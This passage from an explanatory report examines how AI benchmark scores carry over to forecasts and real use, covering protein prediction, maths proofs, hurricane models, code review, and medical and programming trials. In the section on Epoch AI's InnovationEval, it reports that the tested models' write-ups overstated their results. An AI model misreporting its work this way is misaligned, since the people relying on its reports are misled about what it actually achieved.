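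Some of the remaining disagreement may have come from the experiments. For one protein, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. In seven other targets, an assessor looked at 105 amino acids in regions where predictions differed from the crystal structure. Sixty-four of them were close to neighbouring molecules in the crystal, which may have pushed the protein out of its natural shape.

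AlphaFold soon proved useful in laboratories too. When researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal, the measurements leave out some of the information needed to work out the protein's shape. A predicted structure can fill the gap, but usually only if it is accurate enough. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that predictions from the 2020 round had already helped researchers solve crystal structures they had struggled with. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute made predictions for more than 200 million proteins freely available.

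The success didn't extend to every related task. The 2020 round included 22 targets made of several protein chains, and progress on those since 2018 was small. One of AlphaFold's few poor results was for part of a bacterial flagellum, whose shape depends heavily on the copies of the protein around it, but which entrants had to predict as if it were alone. A forecaster who expected the success with single proteins to carry over to complexes would have been too optimistic at the time.

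Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 also predict how proteins bind small molecules, including drugs. In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues tested several of them on complexes published after the systems' training data ended. Accuracy fell sharply as the complexes became less like those in the training data.

The average score on such a test depends on what share of its items are familiar. For example, a system might get 80% of familiar complexes right and 30% of unfamiliar ones. On a hidden test where 90% of the complexes are familiar, it would score 75%. A company working on a new kind of drug target should expect something closer to 30%, even though nobody leaked an answer or tuned the system to the test.

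### The AssetOpsBench contest

A much smaller contest gave a less encouraging result. In 2025, 149 teams registered to improve AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as the chillers that cool large buildings. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes two tracks. Teams changed how the agent divides a job into steps in the planning track, and how it carries out those steps in the execution track. Everyone had to use the same Llama 3 language model.

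Teams could make up to 50 attempts. They saw their scores and some diagnostic feedback on 11 tasks, but never the tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 other hidden tasks. Only 20 teams in planning and 13 in execution reached this stage. The intervals come from *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026).

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
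| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | -0.13 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.35 to 0.87 | -0.64 to 0.45 |

The public ranking predicted the hidden ranking moderately well in planning, although the average score fell by 11 points. In execution, the average score hardly changed, but the public ranking did not help predict the hidden one. The team that led the public ranking fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

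The contest paper's appendix gives a second planning correlation, 0.62, which probably covers only the 11 teams that the organisers ranked in both tracks. The 0.69 in the main text covers 20. The appendix doesn't give the number of teams, but it reports that a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is right for 11 teams. For 20, it would be about 0.4%. The maximum changes in rank are also smaller in the appendix, as one would expect with fewer teams. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites only the 0.69.

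The execution result is weak evidence that public and hidden performance were unrelated. The interval includes a moderate positive correlation, and Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues call the result only suggestive. There were 11 hidden tasks, so each is worth about nine percentage points. Four of them went uncompleted in all 35 runs, so only the other seven could separate the teams, and no team scored above 63.6%.

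From the success rates on each task, chance alone would move a typical team's score by about 11 points in each phase. If the teams' real abilities typically differed from the average by six points, the expected correlation would be only about

$$\frac{6^2}{6^2 + 11^2} \approx 0.23,$$

even if both phases tested exactly the same ability. With 13 teams, a result of -0.13 would then be unsurprising.

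Luck may also explain much of the drop in planning. The organisers chose each team's best public entry, and the best of many noisy attempts usually owes some of its score to luck. Teams also made more attempts in planning than in execution. One planning entry fell from 72.7% to 54.5% even though it apparently differed little from the organisers' starter template, so its drop is hard to attribute to tuning.

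The hidden tasks listed in the appendix are also mostly variations on the public ones, often about the same chillers, although the main text says they covered unfamiliar kinds of equipment. In one public task, agents had to identify which faults in Chiller 6 its supply temperature could reveal, and in the hidden version they had to identify which faults temperature sensors and power input sensors could reveal. So the contest mainly tested whether agents could cope with a changed request.

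A good hidden score would therefore have been poor evidence that an agent could handle other machines. On PHMForge, a separate benchmark that Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues discuss, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings but only 42.7% for motors. They propose ranking agents by predictive validity, meaning how well results on a test forecast results outside it.

### What blindness can't fix

Hiding the test set prevents leaked answers and tuning, but tuning is only one of the three causes that Recht and colleagues separated. Reducing the effect of chance, the second cause, takes more questions. For a system that gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way with 100 questions and three points with 1,000. The only way to deal with the third cause, a difference in the kind of questions, is to choose questions that resemble the work someone wants to predict.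 CASP did this by using proteins whose structures laboratories were already trying to find.

Hiding a test can make its faults harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect it. They found many of the faults in public coding benchmarks by reading the tasks and their tests. On one hidden AssetOpsBench task, a simple question about which kinds of analysis the system supported, all 35 runs scored zero on every measure, including clarity. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues think the agents declined to answer, but a fault in the scoring could produce the same result. Readers can raise that possibility only because the organisers published the tasks and results afterwards. Organisers can do this without spoiling the test only if they use new questions each round.

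## Do forecasts hold better when answers can be checked?

CASP eventually checked every prediction against a laboratory result. Forecasts about AI have generally held better in fields with a similar check, such as mathematics and weather, but only for what the check measures. For example, a software project's maintainers may reject new code that passes its tests.

### How a check helps

A verifiable task has a result that can be checked easily and reliably. The most obvious benefit to a forecaster is that the score measures the right thing. For example, a proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof line by line. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions. A valid proof is the same thing in a school contest as in a research journal, so a forecaster makes fewer assumptions when using contest results to predict research results. A badly written check doesn't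 have this benefit, as the broken tests in SWE-Bench Pro showed.

Checkable answers also help developers train models. Reinforcement learning requires a grade for every attempt, and grading millions of attempts is practical only if a program does it. Newsroom America notes that this training has driven gains in coding and maths, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A forecast that scores on a verifiable task will keep rising therefore depends partly on developers training models on that kind of task.

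Finally, a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and it makes 500 independent tries. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

A right answer among the 500 is useful only if a checker finds it. Someone who picks one of the 500 at random still has a 1% chance of getting a right one. The checker also has to be very good at rejecting wrong answers, because on average 495 of the 500 are wrong and five are right. The table assumes that the checker accepts every right answer.

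| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 91% |
| 1% | 5 | 50% |
| 10% | 50 | 9% |

Even if a careful human expert accepted only one in every 100 wrong answers, half of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

The 99% figure also depends on the model having a 1% chance of solving each problem. A model could also score 1% by always solving one problem in a hundred and never solving the rest, and 500 tries with a perfect checker would still leave its score at 1%. Forecasting the score after many tries therefore requires pass rates for individual problems, like those OpenAI used for HumanEval.

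### From Olympiad problems to research proofs

Mathematics benefits from checking in all of these ways. After AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, it wasn't obvious that the skill would carry over to research, because contest problems have short, known solutions and an open problem may have no solution within reach. In July 2026, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned perfect scores at that year's Olympiad. Three results in research mathematics followed.

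- OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the next day.
- On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.
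- On the same day Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The local smoothing proof is the best evidence that skill at contest problems carried over to mathematical discovery, because no earlier proof existed. Axiom's agents had a human proof to follow, so their work shows instead that AI can work through a very long task without going astray when a program checks every step. It also shows that the program's checks were stricter than those of earlier human readers.

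A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, or whether the result deserves the credit its authors claim. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues also wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.

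Someone who took the Olympiad results as a sign that research proofs would follow was right. But the published proofs don't show how often the systems succeed, because companies don't list every problem they tried. A checker makes it easy to discard failures, so a system could produce famous proofs with a very low success rate. The three results are therefore good evidence that similar systems will solve more open problems, but poor evidence that they will solve any particular one.

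### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they have kept records for decades. Developers train AI weather models on most of those records and test them on later years. The error in a forecast of a hurricane's path is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre.

Google DeepMind tested its cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and published the results in June 2025, in *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI*. The model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's true position than those of the leading European physics-based system. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models that June, so the 2025 season became a live trial. In November 2025 Eric Berger reported in Ars Technica that the model's five-day forecasts had missed by an average of 165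 nautical miles (306 km), compared with 360 (667 km) for the main American physics-based model. The AI model had also beaten the centre's official forecasts of storms' paths.

The test correctly predicted that the AI model would lead. The live margin looks much larger than the test margin, but the two aren't comparable because the live one is over the American system, which is usually weaker than the European system used in the test.

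The lead lasted into a second season. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared forecasts up to September 6, 2026, and found that DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, but had only kept pace with them on storm strength. The official forecasters can consult the model before they issue their own forecast, and AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the centre ranks it among its best tools. This probably improves the official forecasts and so narrows the model's lead.

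Two seasons contain few storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors. Lowry's comparison also stops just before the usual peak of the Atlantic season. Still, few AI systems that lead on past data keep that lead through two years of public use.

Checking can't filter out wrong hurricane forecasts as it can wrong proofs, because a forecaster with 500 possible tracks has to warn people before knowing which one is right. The model therefore succeeded because of the other two benefits of checking. Its test used the same measure that matters in practice, and developers could train it on many past storms with known outcomes.

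### Code that passes its tests

Software has many automatic checks, but they cover only part of what programmers want. An open-source project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into its code. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written patches scored as correct on SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR counted patches that had failed the automatic tests as rejected.

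Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR treated this as the best achievable result and divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still on average 24.2 points lower than the automatic score.

METR's adjusted and unadjusted gaps imply that the models scored about 58% on the tests. Maintainers would have merged about 23% of their attempts before the adjustment and 33% after it. The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches, which gives the 68% figure a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That error alone would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points.

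Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. Making more attempts and keeping those that pass wouldn't remove these faults, because the tests can't detect them.

The evidence on the trend is weaker. The table shows METR's estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Gap between automatic score and merge rate, in points | How much faster the automatic score rose, in points a year |
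|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for human patches | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Not adjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, only models that led at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn project only | 18.3 (4.6) | -12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx project only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap in level appears in every row, but the difference in trend varies in size and changes sign on scikit-learn. A forecaster could lower a SWE-bench Verified score with fair confidence to estimate how many patches maintainers would merge, but couldn't tell whether the same correction would work for next year's models.

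METR warned against reading the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each agent had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thought better prompting could fix many of the faults. The review was also somewhat artificial, because maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks and might have recognised old human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

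The assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests could also exaggerate the gap. METR checked a small sample of failed patches and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found many more overly narrow tests, but it covered only problems that a strong model often failed.

### Grading by what a maintainer would accept

One response is to make the check cover more of what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge the model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Cognition released a harder version of the benchmark in October 2026.

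Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They wrote criteria for a good solution and marked some as blocking. A solution scores zero if it fails a blocking criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

The instructions leave some requirements for the model to infer. For example, they may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part. A thorough programmer would check the related part and fix both, so a model that fixes only the first loses credit. Credit also depends on whether the model reuses existing code, follows the project's conventions and writes tests that would catch real bugs.

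Eight models' scores show how far results on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, carried over.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
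| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, so version 1.1 predicted the order of the models quite well. Scores dropped by 20 points on average, which is unsurprising because the new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. But the drops ranged from nine points to more than 26, so subtracting the average drop from every score would still leave some forecasts off by ten points. A forecaster also couldn't have seen from version 1.1 that the top two models were so far ahead.

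SWE-2, apparently Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. Training on tasks like those in the older version could cause such a drop, but one model's result isn't enough to show that it did. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a best score of 49.1%.

FrontierCode makes part of a maintainer's judgement checkable, but it relies on criteria written in advance. A maintainer might refuse a patch for a reason nobody listed, or accept one that fails a criterion. METR's maintainers refused nearly a third of the human patches their own projects had merged, so no list can predict every decision. The benchmark's scores would be more useful for forecasting if Cognition compared them with maintainers' real decisions on the same solutions.

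### Research with and without a cheap check

Research tasks range from ones that a program can score in minutes to ones that only an expert can judge. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, is at the easily checked end. Its makers took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write code that did better than the original. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks (58%) and four other models each succeeded on 22 to 26.

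The agents didn't have to decide what was worth studying or where a new idea would help, because both were clear from the missing code. The papers may also have been in the models' training data, though copying a paper's method isn't enough to beat it.

InnovationEval, a more open-ended test from Epoch AI, measures whether a model can invent a machine learning technique as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization as the human technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

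Epoch AI can check this task numerically by measuring how much a new method improves a model, but the check is expensive. If each training experiment cost $100, for example, 500 attempts would cost $50,000, whereas a computer can check most proofs for very little. A low success rate that would be good enough in mathematics may therefore be useless here. Judging the methods by their overstated write-ups would have been misleading.

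One human method is too small a sample to support a general forecast. It is also a demanding comparison, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and human researchers try many that don't. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the method. Their training data already included information about it, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues tested work that is even harder to check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. This is a warning rather than an estimate of a failure rate, because the test covered only two questions and the judges already had their own answers.

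The results of 58%, 15% and none out of two can't be compared to measure how performance falls as checking gets harder, because they count different things and the studies used different models. The harder-to-check projects also required more original thought, which could have lowered the results even if a perfect automatic check had existed.

### Does checking cause success or only reveal it?

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models had made progress on tasks that need expert judgement, so their gains were not limited to work that a program could check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether they could use the designs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", but METR's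 staff still didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is real progress, but nobody can turn it into a reliable trend, because METR had few tasks of this kind and nobody can tell from a move between two verbal grades how far away the next one is. Applying the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's other tasks to the design of evaluations would be a guess.

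Epoch AI found something similar when it tried to automate its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI failed every task when a colleague first tried this. On a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. The later models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither they nor four other models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

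Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks AI agents do well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. They succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Programmers can test and time that code, while monitoring a run takes some judgement about what looks wrong. The tasks probably differ in length and difficulty too, so a forecaster can't rank them by ease of checking alone.

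There is better evidence that progress speeds up when developers train models on answers that can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and maths, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write code for unusual machine learning problems. A program can score those answers too, but Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without external tools, as the benchmark requires. This suggests that being able to check answers does little for progress until developers use those checks in training. The evidence is limited because WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

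Part of the difference between checkable and uncheckable work may still come from measurement, because experts' grading mistakes, like faulty tests, make improvement look slower. If experts give the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a model whose share of correct answers rises from 40% to 60% would appear to rise only from 44% to 56%, while a perfect check would show the full gain.

METR graded the same work twice, once automatically and once by the maintainers' expert judgement, which is one way to separate the two explanations. After allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, merge rates should have risen about as quickly as test scores if the tests only revealed progress that was happening everywhere, but more slowly if training on tests had mainly improved what tests can measure. METR's main estimate was that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, which favours the second explanation.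 But the 95% interval runs from about one point faster to 20 points slower, and for models that led at release, from about 20 points faster to 28 points slower.

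## How well do test scores carry over to real use?

Test scores have carried over well to some real jobs, such as reading mammograms, and badly to others, such as giving medical advice to the public. Much depends on how far conditions on the job differ from those in the test. They can differ in at least six ways.

| Part | In a typical test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clear and complete | Blurred, late or missing |
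| Context | The question contains everything the model needs | Some of it is in other records or in people's heads |
| People | The model answers alone | Someone has to ask, interpret the answer and act on it |
| Length of the job | One answer, graded at once | Many steps over days or weeks |
| Cost of errors | Every mistake counts the same | A missed illness costs more than a false alarm, but false alarms use up attention |
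| Goal | The model does the whole task | The model often helps someone who is already good at it |

The chest X-ray models that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from failed when their inputs changed. DeepMind's hurricane model kept its lead in public use, where conditions differed little from those in testing. Most deployments change several conditions at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change hurt performance.

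### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand runs a national programme to find retinal damage from diabetes early, but patients could wait up to ten weeks for a diagnosis after a clinic photographed their eyes. Google had an AI system that could give a result in ten minutes and was about 90% accurate in the lab. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme. All of them were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

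Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* describes nurses photographing dozens of patients as fast as they could, often in poor light. The system was trained on high-resolution images and couldn't read many of these photos. It rejected more than 20% of them, according to Dogtown Media's *Lab vs. Real Life*, and those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads.

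If a system rejects 20% of photographs and is right about 90% of the rest, only 72% of patients leave with a correct result. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier test, because it left out the kind of photographs that the system rejects.

The system's accuracy on images it could read seems to have held up. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, and reports 94.7% accuracy in detecting retinopathy that threatens sight. Accuracy is a somewhat generous measure here, because most patients don't have the condition and the system gets credit for each one it correctly clears. Specialists also checked every image as a precaution. A forecast would have been about right on how well the AI read eyes but much too high on how many patients it would serve.

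### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software many hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported.

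The two sides had measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't reliably show when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so when tested on past records, the model could be counted as correct on cases that needed no alert. MedCity News (2021) reports that in use, the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of patients but caught only 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed.

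*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives two more of the study's results. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Since sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, 100 stays would produce

$$7 \times 0.33 \approx 2.3 \text{ correct alerts}, \qquad \frac{2.3}{0.12} \approx 19 \text{ alerts in all}.$$

About 17 of those 19 alerts would be false. A false alert lowers a test score a little, but on a ward it takes up a nurse's time, and staff who see enough of them may start to ignore the alerts.

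The sepsis model's performance at one hospital was also a poor predictor of its performance at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside evaluations of the model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### Chatbots and the people who use them

Performance can drop when a person uses a model, even if the model gives the right answer on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which they had to imagine being ill. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever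 they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website. Doctors had decided the right answers in advance.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients (a model playing the patient) with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

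The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The share of participants' final answers that named a relevant condition was at least another 34 points lower. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only 34% of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be correct.

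The models' ranking didn't carry over reliably either. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users, though the margins of error overlap. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. Exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbots, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. Results from simulated patients only weakly predicted which action people chose and did not predict which conditions they listed. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real people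 varied much more.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) used simulated cases in which the company's system and a group of physicians asked questions and ordered tests to work out each diagnosis. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. Having to ask for information makes this test more realistic than an exam. But nobody in a simulated case forgets a symptom or ignores advice, so the result is much better evidence about diagnosing written cases than about treating patients.

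Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians would have gained 18 points by copying the model's answers, but they gained only two, a difference that could be due to chance. A forecast based on the model's own score would have been right only if the model had replaced the physicians.

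### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that a score carries over to real use comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

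| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work also fell by 44%.

*ESR Essentials* describes an earlier study in which one commercial system raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Detection also improved in real use, as the study had suggested, but specificity there was about 20 points higher than in the study. Such studies typically include far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which probably explains much of that difference.

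In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancer appeared between screenings. This kind of test can show whether the AI marks the right place on an old image, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark. Only a trial could show whether women would benefit.

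Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of these interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93. The difference of 11 is weak evidence of a fall, because chance alone would typically move the difference between two such counts by about $\sqrt{82 + 93} \approx 13$. In this trial, Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate wasn't more than 20% higher with AI, and they did, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher.

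AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

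Little changed between the tests and the clinics. The software read ordinary mammograms, which contained most of the information it needed. A radiologist still looked at every image and made the decision, and a second reader checked the riskiest ones. Radiologists could use the software's marks without having to ask it the right question. Colonoscopy has a similar setup, in which software highlights possible growths during the procedure. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

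People who get used to this kind of help may also become worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study in which doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before such software was introduced, and in 22.4% when working without it after they had got used to it. The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop.

### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, AI models were doing well on coding benchmarks, and earlier experiments had found that AI helped programmers work faster. One measured a 56% speed-up, but its task was to write a basic web server from scratch. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial on real work.

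The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
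|---|---|
| 34 economists' forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that took two hours without AI would take about 1 hour 31 minutes with AI according to the developers' forecast, but 2 hours 23 minutes according to the measured effect. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%.

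The experts had seen a detailed description of the trial, so they weren't guessing from benchmarks alone. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and knew their projects very well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Its code was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or fixing its output. The AI's missing context and the expertise of the developers it was compared with therefore mattered at least as much as its coding ability.

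In August 2025 METR started a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier experiment now needed about 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits needed 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will measure a saving of only 8%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation in METR's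 data. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, compared with 6% overall.

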